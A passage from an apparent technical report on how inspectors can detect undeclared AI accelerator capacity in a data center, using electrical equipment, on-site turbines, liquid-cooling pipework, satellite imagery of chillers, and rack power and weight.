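Cases 3 and 4 need little or no spare capacity. For Case 3, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators that Meta built on a 150 MW supply. The paper's planning figures show that the same supply could support either 108,000 H100s or 86,000 GB200s, and that the GB200s would provide 1.9 times the total performance of the H100s. An inspector who looked only at transformers would see no difference between the two.

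Operators can't always use all the spare capacity between peak load and supply, because some of it may be in the wrong place. Meta's site has five buildings, each with twelve main switchboards rated at about 3 MW. Ardestani and colleagues found that the racks' power budgets left an average of 160 kW unused at each switchboard, but 13 percent of the switchboards had less than 50 kW left. They estimate that this imbalance strands 5 to 10 percent of the power. Moving accelerator racks to even out the load would have required re-laying too much optical fiber.

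If 5 to 10 percent of the 20 MW in the invented building were stranded, only 6 to 7 MW of the 8 MW would be usable, and Case 1 would barely fit. If the building also had eight switchboards with 1 MW to spare on each, each could supply seven of the new racks, so the 50 racks would need all eight. Placing the racks side by side would then require new cables from the more distant switchboards. Heavy new cables between halls are therefore worth looking for even when every transformer matches the baseline.

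### Getting more from the same equipment

The calculation so far uses nameplate ratings as the limit, but operators have several ways to connect more equipment than this would allow. One is oversubscription, which means connecting machines whose combined maximum demand exceeds the supply, expecting that they won't all peak at once. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) describes how designers look for rows of servers that consistently draw less than their budget and "borrow" the difference to power additional rows. If demand then rises too far, software has to slow the servers down.

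Meta has applied the same idea to AI. For the new cluster, its planners raised the IT power allowed per main switchboard from 2.5 to 2.7 MW. Across 60 switchboards, this increased the planned supply from 150 to 162 MW, or 8 percent. Ardestani and colleagues write that such limits "are not hard constraints" and are useful only for planning. The same 8 percent increase would raise the invented building's supply to 21.6 MW and its spare capacity to 9.6 MW, enough for 68 racks.

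Circuit breakers set a firmer limit, although they react slowly to small overloads. One of Meta's distribution panels may tolerate a 10 percent overload for 17 minutes but trips after a minute at a 40 percent overload. To prevent tripping, Meta's software averages the load over seven seconds and lowers the accelerators' power limits when a switchboard or panel reaches 97 percent of its rating. The operator can then run the equipment close to its limit for months without new hardware.

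Operators can also set each accelerator to use less than its maximum power. When Meta planned its GB200 cluster, it limited each accelerator to 960 watts instead of 1,200. According to the planning figures, the lower limit made room for 86,000 accelerators instead of 74,000 and, because each chip lost little speed, increased the cluster's total performance by about 11 percent. After installation, engineers tested the racks and concluded that they could raise the limit to 1,020 watts, a change that would leave no physical trace for an inspector to find.

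*Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) tests a similar limit on a server with eight accelerators, which could use 6,000 watts together but are limited to 4,800 in the experiment. At that limit, the power for four servers' accelerators at full draw would support five servers' accelerators.

In Meta's plan, the lower limit reduced the power budget of a whole rack by 12 percent. The same reduction would cut the invented building's new racks from 140 kW to about 124 kW each. With 8 percent oversubscription as well, the building could power 77 racks with 5,544 accelerators, about a third more than in the nameplate calculation.

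How far operators can oversubscribe power depends on whether the existing accelerators train models or run finished ones (inference). *Lit Silicon* (2025) reports that oversubscription is common in production, and that inference leaves ample room for it while training leaves less, because training uses nearly all the power allotted to it. In *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), better power control on a single server with Nvidia B200s reduced average power during inference by 22.6 percent, which would make room for about 29 percent more copies of the service on the same power budget. If all 8,000 accelerators in the invented building ran inference, a similar saving would free 2.3 MW, enough for 16 more racks. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the result is for average power on one server and the building has to handle peak power.

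Reserve equipment could make a much larger difference. The table shows how much IT power the transformers in the invented building could support if the operator loaded all of them, including the reserve. The racks again draw 140 kW each.

| Reserve | 3 MVA transformers | IT power with every transformer fully loaded | Room above the 12 MW peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 20.5 MW | 8.5 MW, or 60 racks |
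| N+1 | 10 | 22.8 MW | 10.8 MW, or 77 racks |
| 2N | 18 | 41.0 MW | 29.0 MW, or 207 racks |

In a 2N building, the existing transformers could thus carry all 200 racks of Case 2. *Bit2Watt* (2026) describes 2N as typical of the largest modern data centers, so this is a realistic possibility. The operator would give up protection against failures, and a single fault could stop a large part of the building. An operator might accept that risk for a training run that can restart from its last saved state, though not for a bank's servers.

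Case 2 would still need about 50 MW from the grid or on-site generators, along with a much larger cooling plant. But an inspector can't treat new transformers as a necessary sign of Case 2 without first checking how much reserve the building has. If the meters in a 2N building show that the combined load on the two supply chains exceeds the rating of one, the operator has begun to use the reserve.

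### Batteries and 800-volt supplies

Batteries have traditionally sat in UPS rooms, but in AI data centers they increasingly sit in or beside the racks. According to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), the batteries must carry the whole rack for a set time even if one module fails, and a common design has five active modules and one spare. An inspector can therefore estimate a rack's power from the number and rating of its battery modules. For example, six 28 kW modules can protect a rack of up to 140 kW, because any five of them must be able to carry the load.

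Some storage is instead meant to smooth the abrupt swings in demand that occur when thousands of accelerators train in step. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes small units at each rack or row, and notes that ordinary cloud servers need less smoothing because their loads vary independently. The materials for a 10 kW prototype cost about $3,500. At that price, units for the 7 MW of Case 1 would cost around $2.5 million. Such equipment is fairly specific to training, but an operator can do without it. Ardestani and colleagues, for example, smoothed Meta's load with software that gives idle accelerators dummy calculations.

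Direct-current distribution at 800 volts is a newer sign of very dense racks. Conventional racks take in alternating current and convert it to direct current at around 50 volts. At that voltage, 140 kW requires about 2,800 amps, which calls for thick copper bars. At 800 volts, the same power requires 175 amps. McKinsey expects the change to require redesigning both the IT equipment and the building's power supply. An inspector would look for new cabinets that convert alternating to direct current, and for busways and breakers labeled for 800 volts DC. None of the four cases requires this equipment, since 140 kW racks can run on alternating current. Finding it would still be a strong reason to look closely at the racks it feeds, because an ordinary 10 kW server rack gains little from an 800-volt supply.

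### Counting turbines in Memphis

A site can also generate its own electricity instead of waiting for a larger grid connection. xAI built its Memphis data center in a former Electrolux factory and powered it with gas turbines until the first substation was ready. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* reported that aerial photographs showed 35 turbines. Data Center Dynamics put the permitted number at 15.

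An ordinary photograph shows how many turbines are on the site, but not how many are running. The law center therefore sent a photographer up in an airplane with a handheld thermal camera, and the images showed more than 30 turbines running, according to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*. A few weeks later, the Chamber said that the turbines were temporary, and that about half would leave within two months while the rest would run until the second substation opened and then serve as backup.

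xAI repeated the approach in Southaven, Mississippi. According to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, the company brought in 27 turbines, with a total capacity of nearly 500 MW, and ran them on the trailers they arrived on. Mississippi's regulators treated them as mobile equipment that needed no state permit. The federal Environmental Protection Agency clarified on January 15, 2026 that such turbines do need permits, and thermal images taken nearly two weeks later showed at least 15 still running, as DroneXL (2026) reported.

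The turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, supplied a data center across the state line in Tennessee, so an inspector who relied on state permits or stayed inside the data center's fence would have missed them. The turbines average about 18.5 MW each, so 15 of them could produce up to 280 MW, but the hot exhaust in thermal images doesn't show whether a turbine is running at full or half power.

Two turbines of this size could supply the extra 25 MW that the invented building needs for computers and cooling in Case 2. They might arrive within days if the operator already owned them or could rent them, although buyers of new turbines wait several years. The operator would still need unit transformers and switchgear to bring the power into the halls, so an inspector who missed the turbines could still notice the added equipment indoors.

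### Other reasons for new electrical equipment

Most new distribution transformers have nothing to do with AI. In the Department of Energy's webinar, Brian Rowden of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said that about two-thirds of them go to planned replacements. POWER reports that roughly 55 percent of the distribution transformers in service in the United States are more than 33 years old. Because these figures cover the whole electricity network, planned replacement is a good explanation for a new transformer in an old factory converted into a data center, but a poor one in a building that opened six years ago. The year on the old transformer's nameplate, in the baseline record, usually shows whether it was due for replacement.

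A replacement transformer may also be larger than the original for ordinary reasons. Rowden described utilities replacing 10 and 15 kVA transformers with 25 or 50 kVA models, partly to prepare for electric heating and vehicles and partly to reduce the number of types they buy. A data center may replace a gas boiler with electric heating or install vehicle chargers. These changes could explain one extra transformer, but they are very unlikely to explain nine.

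The operator might have added all nine extra transformers only for better protection against failures. Upgrading the invented building from no reserve to 2N would take it from nine transformers to eighteen, the same increase as in Case 2. Even an innocent upgrade would leave the building with enough transformers for 200 more racks, which the operator could add later. The inspector should therefore recalculate the spare capacity after every such change, whatever the reason for it.

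Growth in ordinary cloud computing is the hardest explanation to rule out, because another 20 MW of web servers and storage would need the same transformers, switchgear and grid connection as 20 MW of accelerators. To tell them apart, the inspector has to follow the new circuits to the racks they feed. The table applies the two tests to each piece of equipment. Its thresholds are based on nameplate loading and 140 kW racks.

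| Signature | Addition that must produce it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| New unit transformers | Above about 8 MW with no reserve; above about 29 MW if the operator uses a full 2N reserve | End-of-life replacement, added redundancy, ordinary cloud growth |
| Larger grid connection or on-site turbines | Any addition that takes the site above its existing grid supply | Cheaper or more reliable power, ordinary cloud growth |
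| New central UPS equipment or generators | None, because an operator can leave new racks without backup | Replacement, resilience work |
| Larger or additional feeds to racks | A single 140 kW rack, unless suitable feeds are already in place | Scientific supercomputers and other dense equipment |
| Storage that smooths rapid power swings | None, because software can do the same job | Protection against brief disturbances on the grid |
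| 800-volt direct-current distribution | None at present | Other very dense computing |

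## Checking the cooling plant and liquid-cooling equipment

An operator who finds 7 MW of spare electrical capacity for Case 1 also needs 7 MW of cooling. The chillers outside, like the transformers, may have that much to spare. But the new racks need a liquid-cooling system, which was absent from the baseline record. The inspector can use the size of its pipes and pumps to estimate how many racks it could serve.

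### Why dense racks need liquid

Racks in data centers that don't run AI commonly use about 10 kW, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nvidia's racks of 72 accelerators use over 100 kW on a footprint of about half a square meter. Air absorbs only about 1 kilojoule per kilogram for each degree it warms. If it warms by 15°C as it passes through a 140 kW rack, the fans have to move 9.3 kg of air, or nearly 8 cubic meters, every second. Through a rack front 0.6 meters wide and 2 meters high, the air has to flow at more than 6 meters per second, compared with less than 2 in the building's 40 kW racks. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat per liter as air for the same warming.

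Designers want the chips close together because short connections reduce delays, so they don't avoid the problem by spreading them out. Amazon gives this as a reason for bringing liquid cooling into the data centers of its cloud division, AWS, and says liquid has become the cheaper way to cool such dense equipment.

Operators can still buy powerful accelerators that don't need liquid cooling. insideHPC's *AWS Announces AI Servers with NVIDIA Blackwell* (2025) describes two AWS products from the same generation of Nvidia chips, one air-cooled and one liquid-cooled. In the invented building, the 7 MW of Case 1 could instead run 700 more of the old air-cooled servers, which hold 5,600 accelerators. At four servers to a rack, they would fill 175 rack positions instead of 50, so the inspector would find evidence of them in the floor plan but not in the pipes.

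A rear-door heat exchanger is an intermediate option. It replaces the back door of a rack with a radiator full of cold water, which cools the air as it leaves the servers. Schneider Electric's *Upgrade legacy data centers for AI workloads with RDHx liquid cooling* (2025) gives a limit of 72 kW per rack for one model, enough for seven of the building's 10 kW servers. An inspector who sees water pipes at a rack therefore has to check whether they end at the door or continue to the chips.

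### Following the coolant from the chips to the roof

The liquid picks up heat in cold plates, the metal plates on top of the chips. In Lenovo's version of a 72-accelerator Nvidia rack, the plates cover the accelerators, processors, network adapters and the switch chips of the scale-up network. Fans cool the drives and optical modules. An inspector can't see the plates without pulling out a tray, but can see the two manifolds, which are vertical pipes at the back of the rack. One delivers cool liquid and the other collects warm liquid. Each of the 27 compute and switch trays plugs into both manifolds through couplings that technicians can disconnect by hand.

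The newest racks are easier to recognize from the front. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says that the company's Rubin-generation servers have no fans, so their front panels are sealed, unlike the perforated panels on air-cooled servers. A hall full of them is also much quieter than an air-cooled hall, where noise can exceed 85 decibels.

Hoses connect the manifolds to pipes along the row. Lenovo sells manifolds that take their supply from the top or the bottom, so an inspector has to look above the racks and lift some floor tiles. For a loop that feeds several heat exchangers, Lenovo's *Water specifications for the secondary cooling loop* requires a way to measure the total flow and a way to set the flow to each exchanger. The valves that set the flow are worth counting because a row with 20 sets of valves and 12 racks may be meant to hold eight more racks.

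The pipes lead to the coolant distribution unit (CDU), which keeps the liquid in the racks separate from the building's water. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the CDU also regulates the flow, temperature and pressure that each rack receives. The CDU usually contains filters, because dirt would block the narrow channels in the cold plates. Spare filter cartridges in a storeroom are a small clue that liquid-cooled equipment is nearby.

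An inspector can learn very little from counting CDUs, because they vary so much in size. Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 SuperCluster* (2025) lists a 250 kW unit for a single rack, while Supermicro's *In-Row Coolant Distribution Unit (CDU)* describes a cabinet of up to 1.8 MW that serves a group of racks. Case 1 could use 50 of the first or four of the second. It might even need none in the hall, since Data Center Frontier's *From Row-Level CDUs to Facility-Scale Cooling* reports that the manufacturer DCX wants to replace dozens of units with one central hub outside the hall. The inspector therefore has to visit the pump rooms too.

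Adding up the CDU ratings gives an upper limit on the liquid-cooled load, but often a very loose one. *High Density Reference Design for AI*, from the power and cooling equipment maker Vertiv, describes a design that closely resembles Case 1. It has 48 racks at 130 kW and 48 smaller racks for storage and networking, which total 6.9 MW. Each of its six groups of racks has two 1,368 kW CDUs, so that cooling continues if one fails. Together the twelve CDUs could handle 16.4 MW, more than three times the 5 MW of heat they carry in this design.

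Leaks are a serious risk near so much electricity, so builders place drip pans and leak-detection ropes, which sense moisture along their length, under the equipment. These are cheap and easy to spot, and an operator has little reason to install them in a hall without liquid. Stored coolant is less reliable evidence of liquid cooling because the drums may be on site for only a week. NVIDIA says that operators fill the loop once and then run it closed for the life of the facility. The coolant is typically three parts water to one part propylene glycol, an antifreeze.

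The building's water carries heat from the CDU outdoors to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, or to a dry cooler, which is a large radiator with fans. Rubin servers accept coolant at up to 45°C. Outdoor air is almost always cooler than that, so in many climates dry coolers can cool the water without chillers for most of the year. An operator who installs these servers may therefore add dry coolers without changing the number of chillers.

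### Calculating flow and pipe size

The heat that a stream of water can carry depends on how much water flows and how much it warms up:

Q = m × c × ΔT

Q is the heat in kilowatts, m is the flow in kilograms per second, c is the heat a kilogram of water absorbs per degree (4.19 kilojoules), and ΔT is the rise in temperature. In NVIDIA's example, coolant enters a server at 45°C and leaves at about 55°C, a rise of 10°C. If the building's water warms by the same amount, removing the 7 MW of heat in Case 1 requires a flow of 7,000 ÷ (4.19 × 10), or 167 kg per second.

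That is 0.167 cubic meters per second. Water in a large pipe might move at 2 meters per second, so the pipe needs a cross-section of 0.084 square meters, or a diameter of 33 cm. A second pipe of the same size has to carry the water back. Case 2 needs four times the flow, 668 kg per second, and therefore twice the diameter, about 65 cm.

These results are slightly too high because some heat still leaves the racks by air. Manufacturers give different figures for the share that goes to liquid, even for the same kind of rack. HPE lists an Nvidia GB200 rack at 132 kW, with 115 kW (87 percent) going to liquid and 17 kW to air. Slides in M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (2025) give 80 percent for the GB200 and 87 percent for its successor, the GB300, while Lenovo gives 90 percent for the GB300. The table shows how the lowest and highest figures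 change the results.

| | All heat to liquid | 90 percent to liquid | 80 percent to liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: flow | 167 kg/s | 150 kg/s | 134 kg/s |
| Case 1: pipe diameter | 33 cm | 31 cm | 29 cm |
| Case 1: heat left in the hall air | None | 0.7 MW | 1.4 MW |
| Case 2: flow | 668 kg/s | 601 kg/s | 535 kg/s |
| Case 2: pipe diameter | 65 cm | 62 cm | 58 cm |
| Case 2: heat left in the hall air | None | 2.8 MW | 5.6 MW |

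The temperature rise and the speed of the water matter more than this correction. QCT (2025), a server manufacturer, says that a GB200 rack needs up to 130 liters per minute. At that rate, fifty racks would need about 108 kg per second, and the water would warm by 14°C instead of 10°C. QCT also limits the liquid to 45°C entering the rack and 65°C returning from it. If the building's water could warm by the full 20°C between those limits and moved at 3 meters per second, a pipe only 19 cm across could carry all 7 MW. An inspector who finds a 20 cm pipe therefore shouldn't rule out Case 1 from its width alone. The inspector can read the maximum flow from the pump nameplates and the temperature rise from thermometers on the two pipes.

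An operator may also not need a single large new pipe, because the building already has a water main that feeds the coils of its room air units. By the same calculation, a main for 20 MW is about 55 cm across, and at the current 12 MW it would carry only 60 percent of its capacity. Contractors could connect several branches to it near the new racks. Each group in the Vertiv design sends 832 kW to liquid, which needs a pair of pipes just 11 cm across. The inspector should therefore add up the cross-sectional areas of all new branches, measuring the pipes without their insulation, which can add several centimeters on each side.

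Another check is the liquid needed to fill a large new main. If Case 1 used 100 meters of 33 cm pipe in each direction, the pipes would hold about 17 cubic meters. Filling them with the 30 percent propylene glycol mixture used in Vertiv's chillers would take about 5 cubic meters of glycol, or about 25 ordinary drums. A supplier's invoice for that amount would be strong evidence of a new loop, even long after the drums were gone.

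In Case 3, the same calculation helps an inspector recognize a change that the outdoor plant would not reveal. About 70 racks at 140 kW would send 8.8 MW to liquid and need a 37 cm main or several smaller pipes. The heat released into the hall air would fall from 12 MW to about 3 MW, with 2 MW from other equipment and 1 MW from the new racks. Most of the room air units would be nearly idle. An inspector who finds them switched off, or finds empty spaces where the baseline record shows air units, should ask where the heat now goes. Case 4 changes none of this, apart from adding a small amount of heat from extra switches and transceivers.

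### Liquid-cooled racks in an air-cooled hall

Everything so far assumes that the operator connects the new racks to the building's water. Liquid-to-air CDUs need no such connection because they pass heat from the liquid straight to the hall air. They are the main exception to the rule that dense racks require new pipework, and the largest cloud companies developed them for buildings much like the invented one.

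Microsoft's *Liquid cooling heat exchanger units* (2025) describes the company's version, the HXU. Hoses carry warm liquid from the cold plates to a cabinet next to the rack. Pumps push the liquid through a large radiator, fans draw chilled air from the cold aisle across it, and the cooled liquid returns to the chips. The design began as a "sidekick" for Microsoft's Maia 100 accelerator. Data Center Dynamics' *Air-assisted direct liquid cooling* notes that the sidekick has no plumbing connections outside the rack system, and that many data centers have no chilled water to connect to.

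Microsoft employee andy_reg (2025) writes in *Next Generation HXU* that the latest model has a capacity of more than 240 kW per rack, twice that of the first generation. The unit is two floor tiles wide, which is 1.2 meters at the usual 60 cm per tile, or twice the width of a rack. It needs as much air as a rack cooled entirely by fans, but it spreads the air over a radiator with a much larger face, so the air speed is manageable.

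AWS took a similar approach with its In-Row Heat Exchanger, which cools Nvidia's GB200 racks. TechRadar's *AWS is working on proprietary innovative cooling tech* describes a system with a pumping unit, a water distribution cabinet and fan coils. AWS vice president Dave Brown said existing products would have taken up too much floor space, required major changes to the buildings or used much more water. The article gives no capacity or floor area, so an inspector would have to get both from the equipment. Amazon says its engineers took four months to get from a whiteboard design to a prototype of its liquid-cooling system, and another 11 months to deliver the first production unit. Other operators can now buy such equipment instead of developing it.

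Google's version is smaller. *Introducing Brazos* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2026) describes three modules in a cabinet beside the rack, with a combined capacity of 60 kW. This is less than half of what a 140 kW rack needs, but operators can install it one rack at a time, while changes to a building's cooling system can take months. Among server makers, QCT offers a stand-alone unit for 75 kW, and Supermicro offers units for 180 and 240 kW that need no water from the building.

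If the operator used Microsoft's units in Case 1, an inspector would find no new water main and no new branches. But the units would be hard to overlook because, with one beside each rack, the 50 racks would take up 90 meters of row length instead of 30. The building's rows of 25 racks are about 15 meters long, so the racks and units would fill six rows instead of two. The inspector would also find hoses, drip pans and leak sensors, which Microsoft lists among the parts of the HXU.

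All 7 MW of heat would still have to leave the building, but it would now all enter the hall air first. Vertiv's design uses 205 kW room air units, and removing that much heat would take 34 of them. If the invented building has enough air units for its full 20 MW, they can handle the extra heat by running harder. If the operator installed only enough for the 12 MW peak, it has to add more in the hall. Spare units also have to be close to the new racks, just as spare transformer capacity has to be within reach of them.

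In Case 2, the operator would have to enlarge the building's air units and chillers even with liquid-to-air units. The air units and chillers would have to remove 28 MW more heat, and they have spare capacity for about 8 MW. Avoiding new pipes to the racks would therefore save little.

### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

Outdoor cooling equipment is the one part of this system that outsiders can see, and Epoch AI uses it to estimate the power of data centers from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the procedure. Analysts first decide what kind of equipment they are looking at, then count the units and the fans on each one. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts features such as the number and diameter of the fans into a cooling capacity. The last step is a simple calculation:

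IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because power supplies and lighting also give off heat that the plant must remove.

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their cooling-tower model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit document implied. But for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the same model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts later learned that the equipment there was air-cooled condensers, not cooling towers.

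Epoch AI warns that the real capacity could be as much as double or as little as half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, its estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values it could find, and it expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. Those figures may be optimistic, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit some of the same reference data. For the invented building, a factor of 1.4 on either side of 20 MW gives a range of 14 to 28 MW, which is wider than the whole of Case 1.

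Two images of the same site, taken at different times, are much more informative than one. If the equipment is the same type in both, an error in the assumed capacity per fan affects both estimates equally, and the analyst only has to count what is new. A building that uses chillers like Vertiv's, with 1,481 kW each, needs 14 of them for 20 MW and would need about 13 more to reach the 40 MW of Case 2. That increase would be clear despite any reasonable uncertainty about the fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes this kind of monitoring as one of several methods for verifying future AI agreements.

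Epoch AI says in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the massive chillers of large data centers are hard to hide. But in Case 1, the 14 existing chillers have enough spare capacity to cool the new racks, so satellite images show no change. Some buildings also have almost no cooling equipment that analysts can count from outside. Epoch AI points out that AWS's standard design has no obvious external fans, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium accelerators.

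An inspector inside the fence can remove most of these uncertainties. The inspector can read nameplates instead of estimating capacity from fan counts, check the cooling diagram to see which units are in reserve, and, in an AWS-type building, examine the air-handling equipment hidden by the roof. Most importantly, the inspector can trace the pipes to see whether water goes to room air units, which could be cooling any kind of computer, or to CDUs, which serve the racks in question. Flowmeters on the CDU pipes can also show how much heat those racks give off, for comparison with the electricity meters.

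### Other reasons for liquid cooling

Operators often install liquid cooling to save energy. Lenovo says it reduces the power used by server fans and room air conditioning, and may make chillers unnecessary. NVIDIA, which sells the equipment, estimates that a 50 MW facility can save more than $4 million a year. At that rate, the invented building would save about $1 million a year. That would help an operator decide which new servers to buy, but it is a poor reason to take apart 1,000 working servers and fit cold plates to their chips. If an operator did so anyway, the inspector should ask how the saved electricity is being used, because server fans count toward IT power and removing them lets the same supply run more accelerators.

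Scientific and commercial computing can require the same equipment as AI training. Lenovo offers its GB300 rack for engineering simulation, financial modeling, rendering and energy research as well as AI. Ordinary office software has also run on liquid-cooled servers. Microsoft once placed cloud servers in tanks of boiling liquid so they could safely run faster during sudden peaks, such as the early-afternoon rush to join Teams meetings. But those processors were in tanks, and an inspector who finds manifolds and cold plates in a 140 kW rack can rule out most such uses by opening the rack.

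The explanation that the racks are for inference is harder to test, because training may use identical racks. AWS's *New Amazon EC2 P6e-GB200 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs* advertises the same liquid-cooled racks for both training and inference. The cooling equipment therefore can't show which use the racks are for, though an agreement that limits training capacity may count them in either case.

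A landlord may also have prepared a hall for a tenant who never came. The inspector would then find CDUs and pipes but no racks, or valves with nothing attached. It is easy to check during the visit whether this equipment has been used. If it hasn't, the loop may be dry, the pumps' hour counters should read close to zero, and the filters should be clean. Amazon says it designed its system to add liquid cooling only where needed and avoid the expense elsewhere, so unused equipment would be more surprising in an AWS building than in one a landlord built to attract tenants. The baseline record should include unused equipment in both kinds of building.

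### How large an addition would have to show

Every liquid-cooled rack needs a CDU, whether the CDU passes the heat to water or to air. The CDU for even one such rack is hard to hide from an inspector who can visit the pump rooms and open enough racks to find the small units inside them. If an inspector with this access finds no CDUs, they can rule out the 50 racks of Case 1 and the 70 racks of Case 3. This doesn't rule out air-cooled accelerators, and the spare electrical capacity could power 5,600 of them. Finding CDUs doesn't prove that the building is used for AI, but it is stronger evidence than finding transformers, because few loads other than AI and scientific computing are dense enough to need CDUs.

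The inspector can count on added AI racks needing new pipework only after ruling out liquid-to-air units. Without them, even one 140 kW rack needs a pair of pipes about 4 cm across if the water warms by 10°C, and the pipes for 50 racks would be obvious overhead or under the floor. New pipes have more innocent explanations than new CDUs, since rear-door heat exchangers and extra room air units also need water.

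Of these signs, new outdoor equipment requires the largest addition. If the building has 14 chillers and no reserve, the operator must install more outdoor equipment once an addition exceeds about 8 MW. If it has two more chillers in reserve, as Vertiv's design does for a smaller load, the operator could use all 16 to remove 23.7 MW, which leaves room for 83 racks above the 12 MW peak. Engineers size chillers for hot days, so the same plant can remove more heat in winter, and an operator could fit in still more racks by slowing a training run during the few hottest weeks. Like new transformers, new chillers are ambiguous evidence until the inspector traces their pipes to a rack.

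## Checking rack power, weight and accelerator counts

Every feed and coolant hose the inspector has followed ends at a rack. The inspector still has to find out how many accelerators the racks hold, what kind they are, and whether they match the baseline record. Anyone with the rack plan can count the racks in about an hour, but finding out what is inside them takes much longer and requires help from the operator's staff.

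### Recognizing an accelerator rack

In most server racks, each server has its own power supplies and plugs into a power strip at the back. Racks of H100 servers are powered the same way, but the servers are larger. The 72-accelerator racks work differently because Nvidia designed the whole rack as one machine, which it calls an NVL72.

NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to the GB200 version, describes 18 thin compute trays, each with four accelerators and two processors, and nine switch trays for the scale-up network. Power shelves in the same rack convert alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts, and a vertical copper busbar carries the direct current to the trays. Thick flexible cables called whips connect the shelves to a power panel elsewhere in the hall.

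An inspector can learn most from the back of the rack, where the busbar runs up the middle with a coolant manifold on each side. The back also holds the cable cartridges, which are closed cases of copper wires that connect every accelerator to every switch tray. Lenovo lists four per rack. The cartridges are the most specific of these signs because ordinary servers don't need a scale-up network. A busbar is weaker evidence because some large cloud companies have long used busbars for ordinary servers.

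Counting power shelves gives an upper limit on the rack's power. Each shelf can deliver 33 kW, so the eight in a GB200 rack could deliver 264 kW. Half are in reserve, which leaves 132 kW for a rack that draws about 120 kW. Lenovo also sells its GB300 rack with six shelves and no redundancy. Those six could deliver 198 kW, although the rack is rated at 135 kW.

The busbar's rating is a closer guide. Lenovo's is rated at 1,400 amps, or 70 kW at 50 volts. The power shelves sit at the top and bottom of the rack, so current can enter the busbar from both ends, which lets it carry about 140 kW in total.

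Other makers group their accelerators differently. Google puts 64 of its Ironwood TPUs in a rack, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 accelerators over 12 racks, with four more racks for the network. An inspector who multiplied the number of racks by 72 at either kind of site would miscount the accelerators, so the baseline record needs to include the maker's drawings.

### Power, weight and floor load

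The table compares the invented building's H100 racks with three generations of NVL72.

| Rack | Accelerators | Power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four H100 servers | 32 | 40 kW | About 0.7 tonnes, assuming 130 kg per server |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | About 120 kW | 1.36 tonnes |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 135 kW, with peaks up to 155 kW | More than 0.86 tonnes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 190 to 230 kW (estimates) | About 1.8 tonnes |

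The GB200's weight comes from TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*. The GB300 figure is the sum of Lenovo's weights for the empty rack, compute trays and switch trays. The complete rack is considerably heavier because it also contains power shelves, manifolds, cable cartridges and coolant.

The power draw of a Vera Rubin rack is uncertain. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* gives the rack's weight and two power figures, one for a slower setting and one for a faster setting. But Spheron's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Guide* notes that NVIDIA has published no power figure for the rack, and that both numbers come from a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* supports the higher figure, because Supermicro sizes its cooling for 227 kW per rack.

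Estimates based on a whole site's power vary even more. NVIDIA says that a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 Rubin accelerators. Supermicro allows 5 MW for every 1,152 of them, or only about 23,000 in 100 MW. The two companies probably count different supporting equipment and assume different power limits for the chips. Even if an inspector correctly identified the accelerator model, estimates of the number installed based only on the site's power could therefore differ by a factor of 1.7.

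Weight matters mainly because the floor has to support it. Lenovo's rack is 0.6 meters wide and 1.07 meters deep, so a 1,360 kg rack of that size puts about 2,100 kg on each square meter it covers. Introl's *GB200 NVL72 Deployment* gives 1,000 kg per square meter as the standard rating for a raised floor (removable tiles on short pedestals) and says such floors need steel plates to spread the weight. An engineer might also treat half of the 1.2-meter aisle in front of the rack and half of the one behind it as sharing the load. That brings the average down to about 1,000 kg per square meter, just within the rating, although the tiles under the rack's feet may still need support.

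New steel plates or extra pedestals are a good reason to look at what stands on them. It could be AI racks, but battery cabinets and full racks of hard drives can also weigh over a tonne. Finding no reinforcement doesn't rule out new racks, especially in a hall with a bare concrete floor, which may carry the load without changes.

The 50 racks of Case 1 would weigh 68 tonnes and hold 3,600 accelerators in 900 compute trays. An inspector comparing the hall with the rack plan could not overlook them, and should ask about even one new rack in a position marked as empty. Lenovo's rack is 2.29 meters tall and can't pass upright through an ordinary doorway, which limits the number of entrances an inspector has to consider.

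Weighing a rack is a poor way to check what is inside it. One compute tray weighs 29 kg, about 2 percent of the rack's total weight, and operators would not want to weigh a rack while it is running.

### More speed from the same 10 MW

In Case 3, about 70 new racks replace the H100 servers. To find out how much speed the building gains, the inspector has to compare the old and new chips at the same numerical precision, because accelerators calculate faster with shorter numbers. The inspector should also use "dense" speeds for both chips. Makers often advertise "sparse" speeds up to twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip multiplications by zero.

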